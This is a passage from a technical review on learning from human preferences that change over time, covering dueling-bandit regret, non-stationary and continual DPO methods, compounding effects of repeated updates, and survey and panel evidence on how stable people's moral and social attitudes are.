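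A group's preferences can also form a cycle even when every member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one user ranks the styles warm, neutral, blunt; a second ranks them neutral, blunt, warm; and a third ranks them blunt, warm, neutral. Warm then beats neutral, neutral beats blunt, and blunt beats warm, each by two votes to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people rank answers independently and every ranking is equally likely, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Real people agree far more than that assumption implies, which may be why accounting for cycles improves predictions of Arena votes so little.

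Replacing annotators with language models creates a separate problem, because a single model's judgments can be inconsistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports transitivity violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Overall, human votes depart from Bradley-Terry by much less than the T/8 construction does. METASWIFT's guarantee doesn't strictly apply, but nothing in these votes suggests losses near T/8. This evidence is indirect, because Arena votes pool many people and prompts, while a reward model scores individual answers to a given prompt. Bakshi and colleagues treat the extension to reward models as a hypothesis.

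### Disagreement that looks like drift

Suk and Agarwal describe preferences that change at random from round to round. Their mathematics also fits a population in which no one ever changes their mind, although they don't make this claim themselves. Suppose half the users always have the preferences in the first matrix, the other half always have those in the second, and each comparison comes from a randomly chosen user. The developers would see exactly the same data as from one person whose preferences switched at random.

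If users disagree with each other, the developers could learn each user's preferences and offer different styles. If one person keeps changing at random, past answers don't help predict what that person will want next, and the assistant can do no better than a neutral style. An algorithm that treats every surprising comparison as a sign of drift might keep discarding data about a population that hasn't changed.

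A learner that sees only pooled comparisons may also miss the compromise answer. In the construction, a Bradley-Terry model would give all three styles equal scores. The developers might then choose the warm style, which half the users always reject in favour of the blunt one, although neither group would mind the neutral style much.

The worst case requires an unusual combination of preferences. Each group must see almost no difference between neutral and its favourite style, or between neutral and its least favourite, yet always prefer its favourite to its least favourite. If each group followed the Bradley-Terry model, the pooled data would favour the compromise. Suppose one group scores warm, neutral and blunt answers at 2, 1.9 and 0, and the other scores them at 0, 1.9 and 2. Neutral would then beat each of the other styles in 67% of pooled comparisons. The worst case is therefore unlikely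 to occur exactly, but a compromise could still be hard to find if users struggle to compare it with more distinctive answers.

Recording who made each comparison would help separate disagreement from drift. In this construction, a user with fixed preferences who compares warm with blunt ten times makes the same choice every time. A user whose preferences switched at random would do so with probability 1 in 512. Real users are less consistent even when their values are stable, so more repetitions would be needed.

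The choice of benchmark also affects what counts as a compromise. An arm's Borda score is its average chance of beating a randomly chosen other arm. Under either matrix, the winner's score is about 3/4 and neutral's is 1/2, so neutral trails by about a quarter in every round and is no longer safe. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) measures dynamic regret with a weighted version of this score. Borda scores exist even when there is no Condorcet winner, but they depend on the set of options. Adding several poor blunt answers would raise the score of any style that beats them easily.

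### Regret bounds for online RLHF

Recent theory of online RLHF deals with prompts, very large sets of answers and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, all of which the dueling bandit results leave out. But most of this theory assumes preferences stay fixed.

Assuming the Bradley-Terry model and one unchanging reward function, Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that a learner can waste comparisons by choosing the wrong pairs. For example, if one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0, an existing method that draws both answers in each pair from the current model may keep comparing the two poor answers, which doesn't reveal that the remaining answer is better. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the method has at least a 16% chance of losing 0.5 or more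 per round for about 11,000 rounds.

Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current model with one from the previous version. They prove that regret then grows roughly as √T when β is small, under an additional assumption about the starting model. A learner whose target moves would face the same problem again after every change.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a regret bound that grows only as log T, even without the Bradley-Terry model. The learner acts on its current estimates and compares each new answer with one from the starting model. Because of the penalty for departing from the starting model, the best policy still gives some probability to every answer that model could produce, so some exploration happens automatically. However, the bound contains a factor of exp(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. This factor is about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

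This method would keep collecting evidence about neglected answers after a change, unlike the ordinary bandit policies with logarithmic regret. But it gives all past comparisons equal weight, so outdated ones would still slow its adjustment.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) allows for cyclic preferences. Since a Condorcet winner may not exist, Lee and colleagues aim for a Nash equilibrium. Without the penalty, this is a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. In the cycle of three users above, the equilibrium uses each style a third of the time. This benchmark would not identify the safe arm in the T/8 construction, because every mix is an equilibrium when all comparisons are coin flips. Lee and colleagues also assume that preferences are fixed.

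*Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) is the closest exception among recent work. It bounds dynamic regret for recommendation as users' tastes change, but its learner observes rewards instead of comparisons. A rating system can provide those rewards directly. A similar guarantee for a language model trained on comparisons would also have to account for the possibility that the best compromise looks no better than the alternatives.

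## Language models trained on preferences that change

DPO gives old comparisons the same weight as new ones. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) modifies DPO to discount older comparisons and tests the result on simulated changes in preferences. Much other work on repeated training aims instead to stop a model from losing old behaviour while it learns new behaviour. Both aims are reasonable, but a developer can't pursue both for the same preference.

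### Discounting inside DPO

Son and colleagues start from a Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's score depends on the time step t as well as on the prompt, so the chance that an annotator prefers A to B can change over time. They want a model that suits people at the current step, T, and they have comparisons only from earlier steps. For each comparison, let h be the lead in score that the model implicitly gives the answer the annotator preferred. Non-stationary DPO minimises the average of

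g^(T − 1 − t) × log(1 + exp(−h)),

where g is the discount factor. With g = 1, this is ordinary DPO. With g = 0.95, a comparison made 20 steps before the latest one counts 36% as much, and one made 50 steps before it counts 8% as much.

The method learns from an existing dataset, so it cannot explore. Son and colleagues assume that the starting model's answers vary enough to reveal the effect of every relevant feature, and that each time step has a similar number of comparisons. The first assumption would fail if the assistant had stopped asking clarifying questions, because annotators would never see any.

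### The timing of the change

To analyse the method, Son and colleagues describe answers by d features and limit how far the true weights on those features can move in total. This limit is their variation budget, V. They recommend

g = 1 − √(V/(dT)),

and their theorem puts the regret at step T at no more than the order of d√V / n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. Standard methods for fixed preferences have a rate of 1/√n, so they need only four times as much.

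The theorem appears to need a further condition. Son and colleagues limit the total drift but not its timing, and they measure regret only at the final step. If the whole change happens after the last comparison, the data contain no information about the new preferences, so no method can learn them, however large n is. Yet the bound tends to zero as n grows. Ordinary bandit regret avoids this problem because it adds up losses over all rounds, so a change at the end affects only a few of them. A guarantee for the final step would have to assume that the drift is spread out or stops well before the data end.

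Steady drift also makes the bound uninformative. V then grows in proportion to n, and the bound increases as n^(1/4).

The formula for g gives little guidance for a large model either. If d were a million, with V = 1 and 100 time steps, g would be 0.9999, and even the oldest comparisons would keep 99% of their weight. Son and colleagues set g to 0.95 in most of their language-model experiments.

### Experiments with simulated drift

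Son and colleagues divided each dataset into 100 time steps and tested the trained models on preferences at step 101. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the model implicitly gave the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Setting | How the preferences changed | Accuracy of non-stationary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial answers with 8 features | Gradually, during the middle third | Over 80% for any g from 0.5 to 0.97 |
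| Survey questions on global issues | From US opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Over 60%, against about 55% for ordinary DPO |
| General prompts | From one reward model's labels to another's | Up to about 20 points above ordinary DPO |
| Prompts that test harmlessness | From labels for helpfulness to labels for safety | Over 10 points above ordinary DPO when the change was gradual |

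In the first setting, the weights move a total distance of about 3.1, so the formula gives a g of about 0.94, well within the range that worked. A sliding window of 33 steps, which includes only labels from after the change, eventually matched discounting. A ten-step window also matched it but took longer to train, and windows long enough to include conflicting labels did worse.

For the survey questions, Son and colleagues used US opinions for the first third of the time steps and the other country's for the last third, shifting gradually from one to the other in between. They kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points, and they tested the models on new questions. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference, although it could in principle have let the model learn how opinions varied with time.

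In the third setting, the labels switched suddenly at step 51, 66 or 81. A short calculation shows why late switches are so difficult for ordinary DPO.

| First step with new labels | New labels as a share of all labels | Their share of the total weight when g = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If the two reward models disagree on every pair and the switch comes at step 81, four-fifths of the labels are the opposite of those used in the test. Ordinary DPO learns the preferences in that older majority. Discounting gives most of the weight to the recent minority, which is enough to change what the model learns. Son and colleagues report that the two methods performed about equally well when the reward models disagreed on at most 70% of the pairs.

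The two methods also did equally well when preferences didn't change. This is a little surprising because with g = 0.95 the weights of the 10,000 comparisons add up to only about 2,000. This smaller effective sample was evidently enough for these prompts, but an average over common prompts would not show whether the model had become worse on rare subjects.

### How far the results carry over

These experiments show that discounting works when recent labels are right and old ones are wrong, but not that real preferences change in this way. Nobody has observed Americans gradually adopting German opinions, and a switch between two reward models involves no people. The example in the lay summary of *Right Now, Wrong Then* is how good language models are at mathematics, which is a fact that changed between 2020 and 2025 rather than a preference. A developer could correct an outdated fact directly,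 without waiting for new preferences to outweigh old ones.

The experiments also relied on information that a developer might lack. Every label had a date, and for sudden changes from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues calculated g from the true change point. If the change came at step 81, their formula would give a g of about 0.76, and the new labels would receive more than 99% of the weight, which is almost the same as specifying which labels to delete. The wide range of g that worked on artificial answers suggests that a rougher estimate might be enough, but Son and colleagues did not report a similar range for the language model.

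Son and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat, released in 2023, and trained only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Before preference training, they trained the model to imitate the preferred answers in the dataset. They don't describe any discounting at this stage, so the starting model had probably learned outdated preferences too. They scored how the model ranked pairs of existing answers, but a model can rank such pairs well and still write answers that people dislike.

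A developer whose preference data has no dates could try to make the model less sensitive to change. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) developed two versions of DPO for users whose preferences differ from those in the training data because of region, demographics or cultural trends. Distributionally robust methods optimize the model for the worst case among all distributions close to the training data. This may suit moderate shifts in an unknown direction, but after a complete reversal the new preferences would no longer be close to the old ones, and robust training would be a poor substitute for new labels.

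Discounting older labels replaced labels for helpfulness with labels for safety, a change most developers would welcome on harmful prompts. But the loss function treats the reverse change the same way, so if the safety labels had come first, the same discounting would have taught the model to abandon them.

### Methods that protect old behaviour

In continual learning, catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during later training. *COPR* (2024) describes a method that learns new preferences while constraining changes to old ones. For each prompt, the method takes a set of possible answers and calculates how often an ideal model would choose each one. It computes these target frequencies from the starting model's probabilities and the rewards, using the formula that underlies DPO.

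The method trains the current model to match target distributions over answers that reflect new preferences, and uses the same kind of distribution to define constraints that preserve old ones. A sufficiently flexible model can satisfy both if the old and new data concern different subjects. But if people have reversed their opinion on the same answers, the constraints work against learning the new preference.

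*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines three forms of protection. The first changes the DPO loss so that training concentrates on pairs the model gets wrong. The new loss is −(1 − p)² log p, where p is the probability that the model implicitly gives to the annotator's choice. The gradient, which determines how strongly a pair changes the model, is about 3% of its size in ordinary DPO at p = 0.9 and about 22% larger than in ordinary DPO at p = 0.1. Because a label that contradicts what the model has learned produces a large gradient, the new loss alone doesn't prevent the model from following a change in preferences.

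The second form of protection is replay. Li and colleagues mix each new dataset with examples from a buffer of earlier ones. After training on a task, they add a random 20% of its data to the buffer, removing the oldest examples when it is full. The buffer therefore works like a sliding window, but training still treats the old labels as correct while they remain in it. After a reversal, the model gets these old pairs wrong, so the modified loss gives them large gradients as well.

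The third works on the change in the model's parameters. After training low-rank adapters on a new task, Li and colleagues take the following steps:

1. They keep the largest components of the change, enough to account for 90% of its total squared size, and discard the rest as noise.
2. They split what remains into a part that overlaps with the directions of earlier changes and a part at right angles to them.
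3. They halve the overlapping part and leave the other part as it is.
4. They add the result to the model and store it for comparison with later changes.

The halving step can delay a correction that people want, because it shrinks deliberate reversals as much as accidental damage. In a simplified case, one earlier update, u, made the assistant warm, and users now want that undone. Training produces the change −u. Since this lies entirely in an old direction, the method applies only −u/2, and half of the original update remains. If each later round of training produces the full remaining correction, a quarter of u remains after the second attempt and about 6% after the fourth.

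### What counts as success

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on six tasks in sequence, including instruction following, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They scored the model by averaging two measures of word overlap with reference answers and a rating from another language model. The last column gives the average change in score on earlier tasks, from the end of training on each task to the end of the sequence.

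| Training method | Final average score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, without protection | 22.3 | −13.4 |
| CPPO, an earlier method for continual RLHF | 25.9 | −8.4 |
| Replay with ordinary DPO | 32.2 | −4.5 |
| LifeAlign | 37.7 | +0.9 |
| All tasks together | 38.0 | Not applicable |

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method. With replay alone, the judge's scores on earlier tasks fell by 7.0 points on average. Adding only the modified loss reduced the fall to 4.5 points, and adding only the treatment of parameter changes almost eliminated it. With both, the scores rose by 1.3 points. The method also preserved earlier abilities when they reversed the order of the tasks.

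LifeAlign's advantage depended on the base model. On Mistral-7B, the judge's final average was 60.1 for LifeAlign and 59.4 for replay, and LifeAlign's scores on earlier tasks fell by 1.7 points. Li and colleagues did not include COPR in the comparison.

Li and colleagues treat training on all tasks together as the upper bound because they assume that every label remains valid. In Son and colleagues' experiments, discounting beats ordinary DPO, which trains on all the labels together. The two studies reach opposite conclusions about pooling because Li and colleagues simulate new tasks being added, while Son and colleagues simulate changes to the correct answers for an old one.

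A developer who used the wrong measure could therefore mistake adaptation for damage. If users came to prefer blunt answers and the assistant followed them, its score on the old labels would fall, and the drop would appear as forgetting in the last column of the table. To judge a model that should follow people's changing preferences, the developer would need new labels for the old prompts.

### Deciding which labels to keep

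Whether an old label helps depends on how far the preference has moved and on how many new labels are available. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of people who currently prefer warmth on some subject. As with a longer window, adding old labels reduces noise but can introduce a bias. With equal weight for every label, pooling gives a smaller average squared error than new labels alone as long as the preference has moved by less than

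√(p(1 − p) × (1/n_old + 1/n_new)),

where p is the share of people who prefer warmth, and n_old and n_new are the numbers of old and new labels. (This treats p(1 − p) as the same in both periods.)

Suppose opinion on a subject is close to evenly divided and a developer has 1,000 old labels. With only 25 new labels, the old ones help unless the share of people favoring one side has moved by more than about 10 percentage points. With 2,500 new labels, the old ones do harm once that share has moved by about two points. The developer should therefore forget old labels faster on tone, which users judge constantly, than on funerals, which rarely come up.

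Non-stationary DPO uses the same discount factor for both subjects. Unlike a sliding window, it never reduces a label's weight to zero, so an old label that nothing contradicts can still have some influence. But all subjects share the model's parameters, and when training is limited, recent labels on common subjects will mostly determine how those parameters change.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If the assistant loses a preference about tone, users might be annoyed until new labels restore it, but if it stops refusing certain requests, it could cause serious harm before anyone notices. For behaviour like refusals, it makes sense to keep old labels even when the formula narrowly favours dropping them.

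### Separating what may move from what should not

A developer could give each kind of preference its own discount factor, perhaps a low one for style and exactly 1 for refusals of dangerous requests. Chen and colleagues support a selective approach in their survey. They argue that continual alignment has to reweight competing memories of preferences instead of treating all of them as equally reusable.

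Separate discount factors would not be enough, because style and refusals share parameters, so training on one can still alter the other. The methods for preventing forgetting would help if developers applied them only to protected behaviour. They could keep a permanent replay set of dangerous requests, or apply constraints like those in COPR to those prompts alone. They could also use LifeAlign's approach but compare new parameter changes only with the updates that taught the protected behaviour, so that it would usually weaken a reversal in style less.

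Chen and colleagues describe a stricter form of separation, which they call isolation, in which new training goes into separate modules while the original parameters stay frozen. This reduces interference, but it can prevent useful transfer between old and new tasks. In practice, behaviors may be hard to separate. For example, an assistant that becomes less apologetic in response to feedback on tone may also become less willing to admit uncertainty about a medical question.

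Bandit theory provides another reason to limit which parts of a preference model can change. When d features describe the options, the lower bound on dynamic regret grows as d^(2/3). If the weights on only an eighth of the features can change, and the learner already knows the other weights, the bound falls to a quarter of its original value. The assistant can then follow changes in tastes more quickly because it doesn't have to keep relearning everything else.

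The benefit of freezing some preferences disappears if developers choose the wrong ones. A fixed preference that no longer suits people causes a loss in every round, and the loss never shrinks. Developers can check for this by continuing to collect labels on protected behaviour without training on them. If the model's behaviour no longer matches current opinion, they can then decide whether it should change.

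How much protection earlier preferences need may depend on which objectives conflict. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to one objective after another to test whether later training degrades all earlier preferences equally or whether the damage depends on how the objectives are related. Its four settings include conflicting preferences and a strong safety signal. This design is more informative for continual alignment than a sequence of unrelated tasks, because in some cases satisfying the new labels may require giving up some of the old behaviour.

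### What repeated updates do to a model

In the bandit models described so far, a learner can switch arms any number of times without changing the arms. Each update to a language model, however, changes the model that the next update starts from.

At the optimum of one round of DPO, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(s/β), where s is its score. Suppose that developers take the result as the starting model for the next round. The exponents then add up, and after m rounds the probability is proportional to

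original probability × exp((s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m)/β).

If people's preferences stay the same, m rounds with the same scores have the same effect as one round with the penalty strength β divided by m. For example, if warm answers score 0.1 points higher than blunt ones, β is 0.1, and the original model uses each style half the time, the assistant is warm 73% of the time after one round and more than 99% of the time after five, although users' preferences are no stronger than before. Repeated rounds would also magnify any persistent error in the scores.

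If preferences then reverse, the sum of old scores makes the model slow to adapt. Five rounds of training on accurate new labels would only bring it back to an even split. Each round uses only current data, but the starting model still carries the effect of all the earlier rounds. Exponential weights without redistribution has the same weakness, and discounting the labels within each round wouldn't remove it.

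Developers could avoid this by returning to the original model for every round. One round on the new labels would then make the assistant blunt 73% of the time, but the model would lose anything it had learned only from earlier labels. A compromise would be to start each round from a blend proportional to

(previous model's probability)^g × (original model's probability)^(1 − g).

A score from k rounds ago then has a weight of g^k. With g = 0.5, the assistant would be warm at most about 88% of the time, however many rounds it trained on the same preference, and one round after the reversal would bring that back to about 50%. These figures assume training reaches the exact optimum. Real training usually stops short, so scores would accumulate less regularly.

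Repeated updates can also damage behaviour that has nothing to do with the new labels. In the study by Li and colleagues, the 13.4-point fall without protection happened even though the correct answers to the earlier tasks had not changed. Each step in that study involved several passes through a new dataset, so a routine update to a deployed assistant might do much less harm, but such updates would happen more often.

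Suppose that tastes drift by one percentage point of approval a month, and that each update lowers approval on other subjects by 0.1 points until someone repairs the damage. With monthly updates, the model lags current tastes by an average of about 0.5 points, and the loss on other subjects averages about 0.6 points over the first year. Weekly updates reduce the average lag to about 0.1 points but increase the average loss on other subjects to about 2.6, so users get worse answers overall.

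This result depends on each update doing a fixed amount of damage. If the damage is instead proportional to how much the update changes the model, many small updates in one direction might do no more harm than a few large ones, and weekly updates would be better. Developers could investigate this by retraining a copy of the model on fresh labels for preferences they know have not changed. Any loss on other subjects would then be a side effect of updating.

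They would also need to look at each subject separately. If harmlessness fell by 20 points and four other abilities improved by five points each, the average change would be zero.

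## How much people's preferences move, and how much is noise

Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on simulated preference shifts. To choose a discount factor for real users, a developer needs to know how fast people change their minds and how much of the apparent change is noise. Some researchers have asked the same people the same questions over days or weeks, and others have surveyed whole populations for decades.

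### Asking the same question again

For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, such as years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

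For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues measured how often a participant departed from their usual choice of patient. This instability averaged between 6% and 20%. It was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

An instability of 20% is higher than it sounds. Even someone who tossed a coin for every answer would average only about 34% over the six answers that three sessions provide, because they would usually choose one patient more often by luck.

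*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study with a similar design, analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Instability was about 10% in the first experiment and 12–14% in the second on comparisons that divided the participants, and 1% or less on those where nearly everyone agreed. Only five of the 52 people gave consistent answers to all the repeated comparisons.

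Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because participants in the second experiment took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Both studies found more instability when a participant's other answers implied that the two patients had similar priority. A bandit learner loses little reward by picking the "wrong" arm when the participant is nearly indifferent, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that who gets the kidney still matters to the patients.

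### Comparing models from different sessions

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. They measured "model stability" by how often two of these models made the same prediction, after correcting for chance agreement. They call the correlation between elapsed time and model stability positive, but the coefficient is −0.12, so agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew.

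Models fitted to different sessions can make different predictions even if the person hasn't changed, because 60 answers are too few to determine the person's priorities exactly. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by generating answers from a fixed rule that favoured the patient who had waited longer and used other features to break ties. In the second experiment, models fitted to different sessions of these artificial answers made the same prediction on 88.6% of all possible comparisons, compared with 79.6% for real participants. Estimation error could therefore account for more than half of the differences between a real person's models.

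Boerstler and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as evidence that people changed how they made decisions, but their comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is real change. Their artificial decision-maker never made a mistake, and a person with fixed priorities who sometimes answered at random would also have had less consistent models than it did.

### Four groups of participants

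Keswani and colleagues split participants into four groups, using the medians of response stability and model stability as cutoffs. "Stable" and "unstable" are therefore relative to the other participants.

| Group | People | Repeated answers | Models across sessions | What changed over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 147 | Stable | Stable | The most important feature gained influence |
| C2 | 49 | Stable | Unstable | The same, starting from more complex decisions |
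| C3 | 55 | Unstable | Stable | Little; people kept using many features |
| C4 | 153 | Unstable | Unstable | The importance of different features shifted |

Keswani and colleagues offer competing explanations for these patterns. People in C1 and C2 may have got tired and started to ignore some of the information, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them as they made more choices. Their earlier answers may be a better guide to what they want if they were tired, and their later ones if they were forming a considered view. People in C3 and C4 may not have formed clear preferences yet, or may have preferred to consider each case separately.

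The evidence for changing priorities in C4 is weaker than it appears. Keswani and colleagues report a strong correlation of 0.74 between the session number and "model shift", which adds up the squared changes in feature importance from one session to the next. Squares can't be negative, so the total can never fall. Random errors in the estimated priorities would make it rise even if the person's real priorities stayed fixed.

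### Prediction errors

Unstable participants were much harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for C4 than for C1. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was five points. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because if someone chooses their usual patient only 80% of the time, a model given only the patients' features can correctly predict at most 80% of those choices on average.

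The researchers looked for drift by training models on one session and testing them on later ones. For C4, the errors of models trained on the first, third or fourth session increased significantly with the number of questions since training. The result for the second session narrowly missed significance.

In their regression for models trained on the first session, the error rate for C4 rises from about 27% ten questions after training to 31% at 240, and for C1 from about 15% to 17%, assuming the regression uses the natural logarithm. Most of the difference between the groups is therefore present almost immediately, which fits noisy or complex decisions better than gradual drift. Growing fatigue could also explain part of the later increase.

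### Survey trends over decades

Two weeks is too short to observe most changes in values. US attitudes to same-sex marriage provide a longer record of an unusually rapid change. According to Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), 27% of adults thought in March 1996 that the law should recognise these marriages. Support reached 71% in May 2022, an average rise of 1.7 percentage points a year. It was still 71% in May 2023 but had fallen to 65% by May 2026.

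Each of these polls is noisy. The 2026 poll sampled 1,001 people and had a margin of error of four points. If the 2023 poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 5.7 points, so the six-point fall is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. The intermediate readings of 69% and 68% make a real decline more plausible.

Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, shows how unusual the earlier rise was. In the General Social Survey, which has interviewed representative samples of Americans since 1972, support for same-sex marriage rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, with a fitted trend of 1.76 points a year. Across 483 attitudes in the survey, the median trend was only 0.24 points a year, and 95% moved by less than 0.97 points a year.

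The pace also varied. AP-NORC's *Same-Sex Marriage and Gay Rights*, which uses the same survey, reports a rise of eight points between 2012 and 2014. A memory length suited to the long-run average pace would have been too long for those two years.

### Changed minds and new generations

Public opinion can shift because people change their minds or because younger people with different views replace older ones. A developer who pools all users might see the same trend in either case. But if only the population changes, each user's old labels remain valid. A model of public opinion should then forget old data, while a model of one user should keep it.

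Support for same-sex marriage rose both because people changed their minds and because younger generations replaced older ones. Rosenfeld found that from about 1992, people in different generations became less hostile to gay relationships at the same time. He cites an estimate that generational replacement accounts for less than half of the liberalisation. Lee and Mutz (2018) also concluded that replacement alone was too slow to explain the rise in support. Using a national panel that followed the same people from 2008 to 2016, they found that contact with gay people, declining religiosity and more education all contributed.

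Lasting changes of mind seem to be much rarer on most other subjects. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 attitudes and behaviours in General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014. Participants were interviewed three times, two years apart. If people merely fluctuate around a fixed opinion, about half of those who change their answer between the first two interviews should keep the new answer in the third. If they have changed their minds for good, more than half should keep it.

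A survey asked 2,259 people in three interviews whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of these, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of them kept the new answer in the third. If answers were only fluctuating, about 129 would have kept it. Kiley and Vaisey take the excess of 18 as evidence of lasting change in less than 1% of the sample.

That calculation probably underestimates lasting change. Suppose 37 of the 257 people had changed their minds permanently and the other 220 were fluctuating. The 37 and half of the 220 would keep their new answer, which gives the observed total of 147. Lasting change would then be 1.6% of the sample, still small compared with the 11% who changed their answer between the first two interviews.

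About 40% of the items showed no evidence of lasting individual change, but every question about gay rights showed some. Support for legalising marijuana also rose quickly in the population, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute its rise in those years mainly to generational replacement. Developers therefore can't infer from the speed of a trend how often individual users change their minds.

The method would not count a shift that affected everyone equally as individual change, and four years may be too short to capture the effects of major life events. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels to reconsider the finding that lasting change is rare in adulthood. It points to growing evidence that attitudes change after important life transitions.

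### From drift per year to drift per label

The earlier formula for the best sliding window uses drift per label, which is the yearly drift divided by the number of labels collected each year. Suppose approval of each of two answers can drift by 1.5 percentage points (0.015) a year, slightly slower than the long rise in support for same-sex marriage. Drift per label is then 0.000000015 with a million labels a year and 0.00015 with 100.

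The table gives rough losses for this drift and for 0.24 points a year, the median in Rosenfeld's data.

| Labels a year | Best window at 1.5 points a year | Loss per round | Best window at 0.24 points a year | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 years | 0.13 | 9.5 years | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 7 months | 0.03 | 2 years | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 weeks | 0.006 | 5 months | 0.003 |

With a million labels a year, a developer can therefore follow society-wide drift closely. But by the time a single user has provided enough labels to average out the noise, some of those labels are years old.

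The total number of labels can overstate how much data a developer has on any one subject, however. If only one label in 10,000 concerns same-sex marriage, a developer who collects a million labels a year gets just 100 on that subject. Tracking public opinion on it is then as hard as tracking the opinion of a single user who gives 100 labels a year, all on one subject.

Individuals may also change much more abruptly than the population does. If support rises by 1.5 points a year because opponents become supporters, 1.5% of people change sides each year and everyone else keeps the same view. Pooled labels show the overall rate but not which users have changed.

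A change detector suits abrupt changes better than the window formula does, but it also needs data. Even the drop from 80% to 20% in the earlier example took about 22 new judgements to detect. If a user makes 100 judgements a year, spread evenly over 50 subjects, collecting 22 on one subject takes 11 years.

### What sets off a change detector

With plenty of data, detecting a shift is easier than explaining it, because a change detector raises the same alarm whatever the cause.

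Fatigue can shift the average choice as well as add noise. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer warm answers, and everyone accidentally picks the answer they don't prefer 10% of the time, so warm answers get 74% of the choices. If fatigue raises the error rate to 20%, that share falls to 68%, although nobody's preference has changed. Collecting more labels from tired annotators would only make the detector more likely to report a change.

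New instructions can have a similar effect. A possible parallel is Gallup's 2004 polling, in which support for same-sex marriage was 33% in early March, 42% in May and 32% in July. Interviewers asked other questions about gay rights first in May, but not in March or July. Question order may not be the whole explanation, though, because support also rose from 28% in March 2005 to 39% about six weeks later, and neither of those polls included the earlier questions.

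A change in who gives feedback can look like a change of mind too. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 78% of people aged 18 to 34 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 or over. Suppose a service had four younger users for every older one, and this ratio then reversed. Average support would fall from about 73% to 57%, even if each age group kept the same views. This drop is as large as nine years of change at the average rate from 1996 to 2022.

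People's answers may also change because the question refers to something new. Kiley and Vaisey found strong evidence of lasting change in people's confidence in the leadership of the executive branch of the US government between 2008 and 2012. The question's wording stayed the same while the presidency changed hands, so respondents might have applied the same standards to a different administration.

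Opposite changes in different groups can cancel out, so a detector that monitors only the average can miss them. Gallup found that 64% of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions.

### Telling the causes apart

Developers could distinguish many of these causes by collecting additional data, as the table shows.

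| Possible cause | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | The same question twice in one session |
| Fatigue | Repeated questions early and late in a session |
| New labelling guide | Old and new guides for randomly chosen halves of the annotators |
| New mix of users | The same people before and after the alarm |
| New facts | People's reasons, checked against a reliable source |
| Lasting change of mind | The same people on at least three occasions, with their reasons |

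Asking the same question repeatedly helps separate random mistakes from slower changes in preference. If someone gives their usual answer 90% of the time, two independent answers will differ 18% of the time, whether they are an hour or a month apart. If answers a month apart differ much more often than that, the person's preferences may have changed. Because the kidney studies repeated comparisons both within and between sessions, researchers could use the same design to measure random mistakes and slower changes separately.

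A developer may need to ask a user the same question several times before being confident that the user's view has changed. Suppose 1.5% of users change their minds during a year and everyone gives an answer that doesn't match their view 10% of the time. If a user then gives an answer that contradicts their old view, the probability that they have changed their mind is only 12%. After two contradictory answers it is 55%, and after three it is 92%. These figures assume that any change came before the questions and that mistakes are independent. A user who remembered and repeated a mistaken answer would make the evidence look stronger than it was.

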